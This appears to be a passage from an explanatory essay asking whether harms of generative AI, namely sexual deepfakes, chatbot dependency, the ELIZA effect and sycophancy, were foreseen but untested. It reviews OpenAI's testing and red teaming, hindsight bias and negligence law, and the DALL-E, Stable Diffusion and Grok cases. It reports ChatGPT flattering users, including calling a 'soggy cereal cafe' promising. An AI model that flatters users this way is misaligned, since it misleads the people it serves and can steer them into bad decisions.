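# Were the harms of released generative AI unforeseen, or foreseen but untested?

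## The four harms and how generative AI is tested before release

Generative artificial intelligence (generative AI) is software that produces new text, images, sound or video on request. Image generators make pictures from a written description or alter a photograph that the user supplies. Chatbots hold conversations using large language models, programs that have learned from vast amounts of text how to continue a passage plausibly. The best-known chatbot is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in late 2022. Three years later, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that it had 800 million weekly users.

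People have since used these systems to make sexual images of others without consent. Some have become dependent on chatbot companions, attributed understanding to chatbots, or made bad decisions after a chatbot flattered them. People dispute whether anyone foresaw these harms and what developers did with the warnings they had. The answer to the second question depends a good deal on how developers test a system before release.

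### Four harms

A sexual deepfake is a sexual image or video of a real person, made with AI without that person's consent. For example, a teenager might copy a classmate's photograph from social media, give it to an image generator and get back a nude image with the classmate's face. The victim may never have used or heard of the software.

The ELIZA effect is the tendency to attribute understanding or feeling to a conversational program. It is named after ELIZA, a simple program of this kind from the 1960s. In March 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other company leaders received a series of puzzling emails about ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the senders believed the chatbot understood them better than any human had.

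Companion dependency is reliance on a chatbot for emotional support that harms the user or is hard to give up. When Replika, an app for creating AI friends, began to charge for erotic messages, distraught users wrote in online forums that they needed their companions to cope with depression and anxiety. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports on a study that similarly found that some users grieve when an update changes their companion's personality. Grief alone does not prove harm, but it suggests how hard the companion would be to give up.

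Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when doing so is untruthful or against the user's interest. In April 2025 somebody asked ChatGPT, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

The last three harms can appear together in a single conversation, since a user who gets constant praise may well feel understood and come back for more. But they need different tests, because sycophancy is visible in the model's replies, sometimes in a single one, while the ELIZA effect is a belief the user holds and dependency may take months of use to appear.

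### Two claims about what people knew

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the emails to Altman had alerted the company to "this new behaviour we hadn't seen before". But Gretchen Krueger, who used to work on policy research at OpenAI, told the same reporters that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

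These statements could both be true, because Kwon spoke about what OpenAI had observed, while Krueger spoke about what people had expected. A company can observe for the first time something that its own staff predicted years earlier.

Krueger also made two claims in one sentence. A harm is foreseeable if a competent developer could have expected it from the knowledge of the time, whether or not anyone did. It is foreseen only if someone warned of it before the release. A warning here means a dated statement, public or internal, that a kind of system will or may cause that kind of harm. Lawyers suing OpenAI mostly use "foreseeable". In a suit over the death of a 17-year-old, the plaintiffs called the death the "foreseeable consequence" of an "intentional decision to curtail safety testing" (Fortune, 2025). The Tech Justice Law Project, writing on the plaintiffs' side of another case, blamed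 the "foreseeable consequences of deploying inadequately tested AI products at scale". Both statements are allegations, and both add a charge about testing to the separate charge that OpenAI should have known.

"Unintended" is also easy to misread. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, that desirable qualities such as being supportive "can have unintended side effects". That may well be true, but an effect can be unintended even when someone had told the developer to expect it.

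### How OpenAI checks a model

A new version of ChatGPT's model starts from a base model, which has been trained on text. Engineers give it good answers to imitate. Then they have it answer prompts, rate the answers with a mix of "reward signals", such as whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and liked by users, and adjust the model towards answers that earn high ratings. They try many small changes separately and combine them into a candidate for release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published that May after the company withdrew the flattering update, describes this procedure and the checks that follow it. It covers one company's chatbot, so it is only a rough guide to how image generators reach the public.

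In an offline evaluation, testers give the model a fixed set of messages and grade its replies, often using another language model as the grader. In 2025 OpenAI's sets covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. Such an evaluation can detect any fault that somebody thought to write a test message for, and it produces a score that engineers can compare across versions. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), its published report on the model's risks and the tests it underwent, gives scores for replies to messages likely to draw out flattery. The main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 and the latest version of its predecessor, GPT-4o, scored 0.145, where lower is better.

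Such a score cannot show how often a model fails in ordinary use. OpenAI builds its harder test sets around cases that its existing models handle badly, so a score of 0.9 on one of them does not mean that one real conversation in ten goes wrong. Test sets also become less useful over time. By August 2025, the company's recent models scored close to perfect on its standard set of requests for forbidden content. The set could no longer distinguish a better model from a slightly worse one, and OpenAI had written a harder set.

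Expert spot checks have no fixed questions and no score. Before launch, people who design the model's behaviour spend a long time talking to it, which OpenAI staff informally call "vibe checks". These testers can notice new faults that nobody has written a test for. But they can report only an impression, which managers can easily discount when the numbers look good, as OpenAI's managers did in April 2025.

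At that time, OpenAI described only its safety evaluations as blocking, meaning that a bad result would stop or delay a release. These evaluations were "mostly focused on direct harms performed by a malicious user". For the most powerful models, they included what the company calls frontier risk, such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. OpenAI also tested how its models answered questions about suicide and health. It tested for hallucination (confident false statements) and deception, but used those tests more to track progress than to hold back a launch.

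Planning around a malicious user makes sense for sexual deepfakes, where one person sets out to wrong another. The other three harms involve no malicious user. The person harmed is the customer, who asked for the conversation and may have enjoyed it. Every developer works from some threat model, a list of the harms it guards against that specifies who causes each harm, how, and who suffers it. A threat model that starts from bad actors has no obvious place for harm to that customer.

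In red teaming, a developer asks testers to try to make a system misbehave or cause harm. OpenAI used testers from inside and outside the company and reserved red teaming for frontier models and risky new products, partly to find risks that nobody had listed. Some of this testing is now automated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which automated attackers probe the model, respond to its answers and change tactics over several turns. The model passes only if it withstands every attack in the series. This is a strict standard, since a model would withstand 100 attacks only about 37% of the time even if each had an independent 1% chance of success. Still, red teamers mostly find what a determined attacker could get out of a model. A lonely person who talks to the model every night for three months isn't attacking it, and a tester with a deadline can hardly reproduce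 that kind of use.

After a new version passes the safety checks, OpenAI runs an A/B test, giving it to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and use with those of other users. In 2025 it looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, choices between two answers side by side, and patterns of use. This is the only check on the list that involves ordinary people using the model for their own purposes. But votes and usage measure whether users like the model, which is a poor guide to these four harms. Users may well give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that flatters them, and the people depicted in deepfakes don't get to vote.

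Developers can also use an A/B test to count bad replies directly. In a random sample of replies from early tests of GPT-5, OpenAI found 69% less sycophancy than with GPT-4o in replies to free users and 75% less in replies to paying users. Rare harms are much harder to count. OpenAI estimated, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. In a hypothetical test on 10,000 people, that would be seven users and fifteen users, respectively. If a new version raised the seven to ten, nobody could tell the increase from chance. OpenAI acknowledged "wide error bars" on such counts in its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). On mental health, GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than its predecessor in the offline exam and slightly better in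 the A/B test, but OpenAI had little statistical confidence in the improvement.

In the spring of 2025, one kind of check could formally block a launch, although managers could hold a model back for any reason. After the April update, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try some models early.

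The tests have changed since then. By May 2026, OpenAI was testing for emotional reliance, poor handling of mental illness, and self-harm by running long conversations between the model and simulated users (*GPT-5.5 Instant System Card*, 2026). Graders marked every reply, whereas in older tests they marked only the last. These conversations resemble a lonely user's more closely than red teaming did. By September 2026, OpenAI had also introduced tests that a model must pass before wide use inside the company, but these concern models overstepping their instructions, which has little to do with the four harms.

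### Five steps from warning to release

A warning has to get through five steps before it can affect a release:

1. Someone gives a warning of the harm.
2. The developer lists the risk in its threat model.
3. The developer has a test, its own or borrowed, that measures the harm.
4. The developer runs that test on the version it is about to release.
5. A bad result can stop the release.

A harm was unforeseen if nobody warned of it, and foreseen but untested if somebody did and the process then failed at step two, three or four. A failure at step five fits neither description, because the developer knew of the risk and measured it but had no rule for withholding the system based on the result. Knowing which step failed does not settle whether the developer is to blame, since a developer may have a good reason to leave a risk off its list, such as a vague warning or a harm that looked minor.

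Step two is the hardest for an outsider to check, because developers rarely show anyone the full list. What a company monitors after release is a clue to what is on its list. In early 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child-exploitation material, but did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

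GPT-5 is an example of step three. When OpenAI launched it in August 2025, the company said it was studying emotional dependency but found it hard to measure, in part because cases seemed rare. It had no finished test. That autumn it built one, along with a test of how the model responds to signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, and ran both on the August version. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports the results on a scale where 1 is perfect. The August version, which had been ChatGPT's default model for seven weeks, scored 0.507 for emotional reliance and 0.273 for mental health. The version that replaced it on October 3 scored 0.976 and 0.926. OpenAI had built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August version was bound to do poorly, and the scores don't measure how it performs in everyday conversations.

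Step four matters because one product name can cover many models. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. In August 2026, two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol were in service at once, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) had to distinguish them by month. Testing the July version does not test the August one. Developers sometimes choose not to retest. OpenAI did not repeat its safety evaluations for GPT-5's "pro" setting, in which the same model does more computing in parallel, because it judged the results for the ordinary setting to be strong proxies. That may be sensible for some harms but not others.

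A worse score does not always mean a failure at step five. GPT-5.5 Instant did significantly worse than the previous model on two of the exams that OpenAI reported in May 2026. Its score fell from 0.867 to 0.703 on gore and from 0.857 to 0.806 on forbidden sexual content. OpenAI released the model, but it runs these exams without the filters that the public version has. For sexual content, it also added a safeguard meant to keep graphic material from reaching users. For gore, the only extra protection it reported was for users it believed to be under 18.

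## What it takes to show that a harm was foreseen

The first of the five steps from warning to release looks the easiest to check, perhaps too easy, because it needs only a dated statement from somebody. People have predicted trouble from thinking machines for decades, so anyone who searches those predictions after a scandal will probably find one that fits. The match might show that a developer ignored good advice, or only that people had made so many predictions that one was likely to fit. Sociologists, psychologists and judges have each worked on part of this problem, and their answers can be turned into four questions to ask about any old warning.

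### Unanticipated, or only unintended?

In 1936 the American sociologist Robert K. Merton asked why deliberate action so often has consequences that the actor did not anticipate. He gave five reasons. The simplest is ignorance, where the actor lacks the relevant knowledge and may have had no practical way to get it. Another is error, where the actor has the knowledge but misapplies it, often by assuming that whatever worked last time will work again. A company whose chatbot had caused little trouble as a homework helper might make this mistake when people started to confide in it.

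Merton's third reason was what he called the "imperious immediacy of interest", when people want the immediate result so badly that they don't consider what else will follow. Basic values can have a similar effect when people feel bound to act on them regardless of the results. Merton's example was the Protestant ethic, in which believers had a duty to work hard and spend little. They grew rich, and their wealth weakened the habit of self-denial. His last reason was that a public prediction can turn out wrong because people hear it and change what they do.

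Of ignorance, error and immediate interest, ignorance is the best excuse. With the other two, the actor may have had access to the relevant knowledge and failed to use it. So a manager can truthfully say "we did not anticipate this" about a harm described in a memo the manager had received.

Merton wrote of "unanticipated" consequences. Social scientists later came to prefer "unintended", and Merton encouraged this by treating the two words as synonyms in his much-cited book *Social Theory and Social Structure*. The political scientist Frank de Zwart argued in 2015 that merging them was a mistake, because people often anticipate consequences they don't intend. For example, a doctor doesn't intend a drug's side effects, but expects them in some patients and prescribes the drug anyway because the benefit looks larger. De Zwart suggested calling such results "permitted outcomes".

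One of de Zwart's examples is China's one-child policy. He cites research by Susan Greenhalgh, who found that officials had expected the policy to cause a shortage of girls, although scholars often describe the shortage as an unintended consequence. The officials went ahead, kept the subject out of public debate, and told rural cadres to teach villagers that sons were not superior to daughters. In 2010 China had 118 newborn boys for every 100 newborn girls.

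According to de Zwart, the merged word suits nearly everyone, because analysts get credit for discovering something surprising and officials avoid awkward questions about what they knew. Once it is clear that somebody expected the harm, the interesting question is why they went ahead. They may have had a decent reason, such as thinking that doing nothing would be worse.

De Zwart is less convincing when he infers foresight from published literature. He doubts that managers who introduce performance targets can really be surprised by tunnel vision or growing bureaucracy, since the handbooks describe both. But a handbook shows only that its author foresaw the problem and that a manager could have, and many managers have not read it. De Zwart grants that somebody would have to check this case by case.

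### Reading an old warning when you know the ending

Checking what people expected means reading old documents, usually when the reader already knows what happened. Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge a known outcome as more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff ran the classic experiments. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes how students in Israel read passages of about 150 words on events they were unlikely to know. One passage concerned a British campaign, begun in 1814, against the Gurkhas of Nepal. The students then estimated the probability of four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement.

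One group read only the passage. Each of four other groups also read a sentence presenting a different one of the four outcomes as what had really happened, so three of those outcomes were false. Students who were told no outcome gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those told that the British won gave it 57.2%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events. In all 24, reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability, by 10.8 percentage points on average. In terms of odds, the increase was largest for the outcomes that had looked least likely beforehand, which is worrying for anyone studying a harm that surprised the public.

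Fischhoff also asked 80 other students to answer as they would have done without knowing the ending, but their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points too high on average. He asked another 94 to guess how students elsewhere, who had not known the ending, had answered. Those who knew an ending guessed 8.7 points too high. So people overestimated both what they would have known themselves and what others had known.

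Knowing the outcome also changed which facts looked important. The passage on Nepal mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale of relevance, students who were given no ending rated this fact 4.28. Students who believed that the British had won rated it 5.78, and those who believed that the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11.

This last result matters most for old warnings. Hindsight cannot add a warning to a dated memo, but it can make one sentence on page 40 of a risk report look like the report's main point, when a reader at the time would have passed over it. In *Hindsight bias*, Fischhoff credits the historian Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 study of Pearl Harbor as a strong influence on this research. Critics had blamed the American commanders for missing signals of the Japanese attack that had been "buried in noise" before it happened.

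People's memories of what they predicted are less reliable than documents written at the time. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various events on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they asked the same people to recall their estimates. When people believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they had. An employee who says years later that everyone knew about a harm may therefore be sincere but wrong. Gretchen Krueger's statement that some of the harm from chatbots "was foreseen" dates from 2025, so it needs support from a document written before the releases.

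Attempts to repeat these experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, from 2021, had 890 participants and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, which is fairly large for this field. The failures date from 2024 and 2025. *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* also reports mixed results within a single experiment. People rated outcomes as less foreseeable after learning them, although their memories of what they had expected still shifted towards what happened.

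People may also be able to correct for the bias better than Fischhoff's students did. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants who first judged an outcome with hindsight gave it a 58.85% chance on average, then lowered this to 49.22% when told to judge it as if they did not yet know what had happened. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a retrospective on the 1975 paper, concludes that the bias appears in many settings and that just warning people about it has no discernible effect. Helping them reconstruct the earlier point of view might reduce it more.

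Showing that a harm was foreseen in an old warning requires reading the whole document, along with whatever else the developer was reading that month. A stricter check is to give the document to someone who doesn't know what happened and ask which harms they would expect. Few critics or companies are likely to do this, since it takes time and might undermine a quotation they want to use.

### How closely must the harm match the warning?

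No warning gets every detail right, so we need a rule for how closely a warning must match the harm that occurred. Courts have long needed a similar rule in negligence law, where people who carelessly cause damage may have to pay for it, and judges must decide how much of the resulting harm they are liable for.

In the leading case, *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961), furnace oil escaped from a ship, the *Wagon Mound*, into Sydney Harbour, caught fire and badly damaged a dock. The trial judge found that the ship's operators could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water. Under an older English rule they would have had to pay anyway, because the fire followed directly from a careless act. The Privy Council abandoned that rule and held that the damage must be "of such a kind as the reasonable man should have foreseen". The oil had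 also congealed on the dock's slipways, a more ordinary result of an oil spill, but the judges held that liability for one kind of damage could not create liability for another. Viscount Simonds also cautioned against judging foreseeability with hindsight.

*Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), decided two years later, shows how much harm the rule covers. Post Office workmen in Edinburgh went for tea and left an open manhole under a tent, with lighted paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy went in to explore and knocked a lamp into the hole. The paraffin vapour exploded and burned him severely. Experts agreed that nobody would have expected an explosion, and the Scottish courts rejected his claim. The House of Lords allowed his appeal because anyone could have expected a child to burn himself with a lamp. It did not matter that the burns came about in an unforeseeable way, or that they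 were worse than anyone would have predicted. Lord Reid wrote that a defendant escapes liability only if the damage differs "in kind" from what was foreseeable.

The answer then depends on what counts as a kind. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Ltd* (1963), decided nine months after *Hughes*, a factory workman had knocked an asbestos cement cover into a bath of molten cyanide at 800 degrees Celsius. Employers had used such covers for over 20 years and thought them safe. Two men moved closer to look. A minute or two later, a chemical change in the cover made the liquid erupt and injure the people standing nearby. The injured man's lawyer argued that a splash had been foreseeable and that this was just a bigger one. The Court of Appeal disagreed and found for the employer, although hot liquid would have burned the man in either case.

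It is hard to accept both decisions. The factory's accident was foreseeable if the kind of harm is "burns from hot liquid", but not if it is "injury from a chemical eruption". Oxford University Press, in *Chapter 8 Outline answers to essay questions*, tells law students that the answer depends on whether one describes the damage widely or narrowly, and that policy concerns may drive the choice. The cases also differ in their facts, since the lamp was a known danger that behaved unpredictably, while nobody had suspected that the cover was dangerous in this way.

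The same choice arises with chatbots. "AI may harm vulnerable people" would cover almost anything, while nobody could have predicted that "ChatGPT will praise a cereal cafe in April 2025." When the dispute is about testing, a sensible middle level is a warning specific enough to write a test from. Suppose someone warned a developer that its chatbot would praise bad ideas to please users. A tester could submit some bad business plans and grade the replies, which could well have caught the praise for the soggy cereal cafe. A warning that chatbots may manipulate people would more likely have led to a test of political persuasion, which could have missed it.

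Courts do not require the harm to have been probable, either. In *Jolley v Sutton London Borough Council* (2000), a council had left a derelict boat on its land. Children jacked it up to repair it, and it fell on one of them. The House of Lords held the council liable for an injury that was foreseeable though not particularly likely, and noted that leaving the boat there had no social value and saved no money. On this view, no fixed level of probability makes a harm foreseeable. A small risk is a weaker reason to remove a chatbot than a derelict boat, because millions of people want the chatbot, but it may still be a good reason to test the chatbot.

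These are English and Scottish rules, and they do not bind the American courts hearing the suits against OpenAI. Courts are also deciding who should pay rather than who knew what, and a harm can be legally foreseeable even if nobody warned of it. Statutes that impose duties about foreseeable risks raise the same issue. To show that a harm was foreseen, a warning should still match the kind of harm, as under these rules, but it need not match the harm's exact course or size.

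### Four questions about any warning

Together, these ideas suggest asking the following about each warning:

1. How specific was it about the kind of harm, the system, the scale and the time?
2. Who held it: outsiders, the research field, the developer's staff, or the person who decided on the release?
3. Did it come before the release?
4. How many other warnings did the same sources give?

A warning must identify the kind of harm to count as foreseeing it. Its other details affect how much weight it deserved. A developer with a hundred risks on its list needs some reason to test for this one first. "Some users of companion apps will be distressed when the company changes the app" is more useful to that developer than "people will get too attached to machines", because it names a product and an event. An estimate of how many users would suffer would help even more, but few people can honestly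 give one for a system that does not exist yet, so it would be unfair to disregard a warning that lacks one.

What a warning proves depends on who had it. If a novelist or a blogger predicted the harm, somebody foresaw it, but the developer may never have heard the prediction. If researchers had discussed the harm for years, a competent developer could have expected it, so it was foreseeable. A memo from the developer's own staff shows that someone at the company knew of the risk. The person who approved the release foresaw the harm and, in de Zwart's sense, permitted it only if the warning reached that person. Companies sometimes blur the difference between these cases by saying "we", and their critics sometimes blur it too.

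Whether a warning came early enough depends on which release is at issue. A warning published in 2024 came too late for the ChatGPT of 2022 but in good time for the update of April 2025. Evidence of early harm can also serve as a warning about later versions, so "we hadn't seen this before" becomes a weaker defence each time it is used. A statement made after the release about what people had thought before it does not count unless something written at the time supports it.

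Accounts of a scandal leave out the number of other warnings more often than any other item. Journalists and lawyers start from a harm and search backwards for someone who predicted it, which can turn up an impressive prediction without revealing how many equally confident ones did not come true.

### 400 warnings

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose that various people give developers 400 warnings over several years, each about a different system or a different problem, apart from a few duplicates. Of these, 40 come true and 360 do not. Over the same years 40 harms occur, and 38 of them had a warning. (Two harms had two warnings each, which is how 40 correct warnings cover only 38 harms.)

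A critic can now say that nearly every harm was predicted, since 38 of the 40 harms were (95%). A developer can reply that most predictions failed, since 360 of the 400 warnings did (90%). Both are right, because they are counting different things. Real counts are harder to make, because somebody has to decide what qualifies as a warning or an incident.

The developer's figure is more relevant for judging a decision at the time, because nobody could yet see which 40 warnings would come true. But it does little to excuse a failure to test. Suppose each warning calls for one test, which would catch the harm and let the developer prevent it. Running all 400 tests would then prevent 38 harms, or one for every 10.5 tests. If preventing a typical harm is worth more than the cost of 11 tests, the developer should run them all, even though nine in ten warnings are wrong. The calculation would be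 very different if each warning called for withholding the product. It can therefore be reasonable to test for a harm because of a warning that would not justify cancelling a release.

A developer who cannot test all 400 warnings should consider who gave them. Suppose one research group gave 20 warnings and 10 came true, while everyone else gave 380 and 30 came true. The group was right half the time and the others about 8% of the time. The group's next warning deserves prompt attention, and the developer could know at the time that treating it like all the others would be a mistake.

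Merton's self-defeating predictions complicate the tally, because a warning that people act on may look like a false alarm. Suppose developers heeded 60 of the 360 warnings that did not come true, and so prevented those harms. Then 100 of the 400 warnings were right about the danger, a quarter instead of a tenth. Distinguishing a prevented harm from one that was never going to happen requires knowing what the developer changed and why, and developers seldom publish that.

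## Sexual deepfakes: warnings from 2017 and the releases that followed

The first well-known warning about sexual deepfakes described something that was already happening. In late 2017 the journalist Samantha Cole found a Reddit user called "deepfakes" who was putting actresses' faces on the bodies in pornographic videos. Cole reported in *AI-Assisted Fake Porn Is Here and We’re All F**ked* (2017) that he was a programmer working alone with free software. The videos had visible flaws, but Cole worried that an amateur would next make "a sex tape of someone they want to harass". Many people had already put plenty of photographs of themselves online that could be used for this.

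Cole asked the man whether he had thought about consent and blackmail. He answered that people can misuse any technology and that nobody can prevent it. Alex Champandard, an AI researcher, told Cole that within a few months people would be unable to recognise forgeries. His estimate was probably too early, but a fake can humiliate someone even when every viewer knows it is fake. By mid-January 2018, about five weeks after Cole's article, Reddit users had built a user-friendly application for making such videos, according to VICE's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women's Bodies* (2018).

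In 2018, the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron published an article on what deepfakes might do to privacy, democracy and national security. They expected people to use fake sex videos to exploit and intimidate others, mostly women. They also noted that American law largely protected websites from lawsuits over hosting such videos.

In October 2019, Deeptrace, an Amsterdam firm, counted nearly 15,000 deepfake videos online, up from almost 8,000 the previous December. DW's *'Deepfake' technology sees dramatic rise* (2019) reports that 96% were pornographic, that all of the pornographic ones depicted women, and that people had watched them more than 134 million times. Deeptrace sold protection against deepfakes, so it had a reason to raise concern about them, but a count is easier to check than a forecast. Deeptrace also described an application that turned a photograph of a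 clothed woman into a realistic nude. The makers had withdrawn it and then sold it to an anonymous buyer.

These warnings were specific about the harm and who would suffer it, and all were public more than two years before the image generators of 2022. Some of the same people also predicted that deepfakes would cause political chaos, and those predictions were less accurate. None of the warnings described a program that would draw anything a user typed, but as with the exploding lamp in *Hughes*, the kind of harm was the same even though it came about differently. By the end of 2019, any competent developer of image software could have expected people to use it to make sexual deepfakes.

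### Two image generators in 2022

OpenAI presented the image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022, along with a document on its risks. The document's headings included "Explicit content" and "Harassment, bullying, and exploitation", according to the newsletter article *DALL·E 2*. OpenAI had therefore identified the risk, and it responded by at first admitting only a limited number of trusted users. By May 18 they had made over three million images, and the company was adding up to 1,000 people a week from a waiting list, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022). It opened a wider trial in July.

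Late that year, Casper, Christoffersen and Yew, three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, listed ten of these precautions in *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat*. OpenAI had removed offensive pictures from the training data, hired an independent red team, blocked requests that contained famous people's names, and banned users who kept trying. It also kept the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) private, so that nobody could run DALL-E 2 without its filters. The researchers knew of no clear case of anyone getting particularly offensive images from it. They relied mostly on posts by Reddit users who said they had tried and failed. This is weak evidence, but those users would have had good reason to boast if they had succeeded.

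OpenAI appears to have completed all five steps from warning to release for its own product. But its critics argued that by showing such a system was possible and publishing much of the method, OpenAI had made it easy for others to build one without the precautions. They wrote that the company's risk document had barely mentioned this, which is a little unfair. A press report from the time, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, quotes the document's statement that DALL-E 2 "could motivate various actors to increase their investment in related technologies". OpenAI had therefore foreseen the copies too, but no pre-release test can measure what a competitor will do, and the only sure way to avoid the risk would have been to keep the work secret.

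The most important copy was Stable Diffusion, which the start-up Stability AI released in August 2022. Anyone could download the weights and run them on a home computer. In the model card, the document that describes a model to the people who download it, the makers ruled out several uses, including impersonating individuals without their consent and "sexual content without consent of the people who might see it". The second rule protects the viewer, so a woman whose face appeared in a sexual image had to rely on the rule about impersonation. The makers had taken the list from the card of another image generator, DALL-E Mini, and noted that it applied in the same way to theirs. Reusing the list was sensible, but doing so gives little sign that anyone had worked out who would misuse Stable Diffusion and against whom.

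The makers gave their case for the release in the licence. Rombach and Esser's *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), dated August 22, begins by saying that such models could "transform the way artists, among other individuals, conceive and benefit from AI". Earlier terms had limited the weights to research and forbidden people to pass them on without permission. The new licence let people use and share the model widely if they followed certain restrictions.

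There is a decent argument for releasing models openly. Artists and students can use an open model without asking a company, and outside researchers can examine it. Filters like OpenAI's block plenty of harmless work, such as a painter's nudes. Even Casper and colleagues, who thought the release was a mistake, called openness one of the greatest strengths of machine-learning research, and they suspected that generators of offensive images had always been inevitable. But they argued that the generators need not have come so soon, since a delay gives the law time to catch up. A delay helps in this way only if lawmakers use the time, and Casper and colleagues complained that politicians had mostly worried about deepfakes as misinformation.

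After an open release, a developer has almost no way to limit misuse except written rules. Stability AI supplied a filter for sexual images, but users could turn it off. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2024) still criticized the model because anyone could remove its protections against child sexual abuse material. A company that runs a model on its own computers can tighten a filter the day after a scandal, but Stability AI could not recall the copies people had already downloaded.

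Evidence of harm appeared before the official release. Someone leaked the weights, and users of the forum 4chan made pornographic deepfakes of celebrities with them. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* dates this to August 17, five days before the planned release, which went ahead. By then, withholding the official version would have achieved little. Stability AI could have prevented the harm only by deciding earlier not to distribute the weights.

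The warning was on Stability AI's list, so the process failed after that, most clearly at the fifth step. A test of how readily the model produced sexual images of real people would have been easy to write. But it is hard to see what result would have stopped the company, which was committed to open release and had only a removable filter and a licence left as safeguards.

Abhishek Gupta, founder of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, told a reporter that such a model could cause "real trauma" to people whose likeness appeared in objectionable content. In November, Gupta (2022) called the comment "potentially prescient" in *Unstable Diffusion* and said he had made it "a few months ago". He may have made it before the release or just after, so it adds little to the warnings of 2017 to 2019.

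### Turning the warning into a test

A developer can measure this harm, at least in part, as OpenAI did before launching its next image generator, DALL-E 3, in October 2023. It gave an early version to a small number of users and examined more than 100,000 of their requests. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that about 3,500 of the images contained public figures, sometimes when nobody had asked for one by name. OpenAI responded by refusing more requests, blocking more names and adding a program to detect public figures in finished images.

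OpenAI also wrote tests for sexual imagery and ran them on successive versions. Some tests used innocent requests that had occasionally led the early model to produce suggestive pictures, especially of women. By launch, the rate of suggestive pictures had fallen to 0.7% on a set of requests chosen to provoke them. A separate program checked finished pictures for sexual content. On 64 pictures chosen because they were hard to classify, its first version caught one and its last version caught 50. The last version also wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless pictures on OpenAI's main test set, down from 22.3%.

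These tests were mostly about celebrities and accidental nudity. They were less relevant to the teenager with a classmate's photograph, but DALL-E 3 took only text and could not have produced a classmate's likeness from a name. The risk to private people grows when a system accepts photographs. For its video generator in September 2025, OpenAI restricted uploads of images "that feature a photorealistic person", according to its *Sora 2 System Card*. This also prevents many harmless uses, such as animating a picture of one's grandmother. A developer who wants to allow harmless uses needs to find out first how the system handles harmful ones.

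### Grok and the letter of August 2025

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which by 2025 also owned the social network X. On August 4 that year xAI released Grok Imagine, an image and video generator with a setting called "Spicy" that could produce nudity. A day later Jess Weatherbed, a journalist at The Verge, reported that the generator had made topless videos of the singer Taylor Swift on the first attempt, though she hadn't asked it to undress Swift.

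On August 14, fifteen American organisations asked the authorities to investigate. Their letter, Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI's "Grok Imagine"* (2025), noted that in tests three days earlier the Spicy setting had worked only on pictures the system had made, not on real photographs that users uploaded. The groups called this limit "a small moderation choice" that xAI could reverse at any moment, and wrote that removing it "would unleash a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes".

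On December 29, according to The Independent, X gave users a feature for altering real photographs. People could ask Grok's account to change a picture, and it would post the result publicly. Two days later, Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Users flooded Grok with requests to undress women and children in photographs. In the nine days from December 31, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before.

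The letter was an unusually good warning. More than four months before the release, the groups identified the product, the harm and the decision that would cause it. The match isn't perfect, since they were writing about a video setting in a separate app and X opened a photo editor in a public feed. But people used the editor to do what the groups had described, on a scale that justifies the word "torrent".

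Hindsight can still make the prediction look more impressive than it was. It takes up one sentence in a letter that also criticises xAI's age checks and its use of people's photographs for training. Nobody has counted how many other alarms the fifteen groups have raised, or how many came to nothing. But the whole letter was about sexual images of people who had not agreed to them, so a reader in August 2025 would hardly have missed the warning. It is less certain who read the letter. The groups addressed it to attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission, not to xAI, so whoever approved the December release may not have seen it.

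In a follow-up on January 5, 2026, *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok*, Winters (2026) blamed "foreseeable and purposeful choices by individuals at the company". Because this accusation came after the event, it counts as a warning only for what xAI did next.

### Three million images, or 1.8 million?

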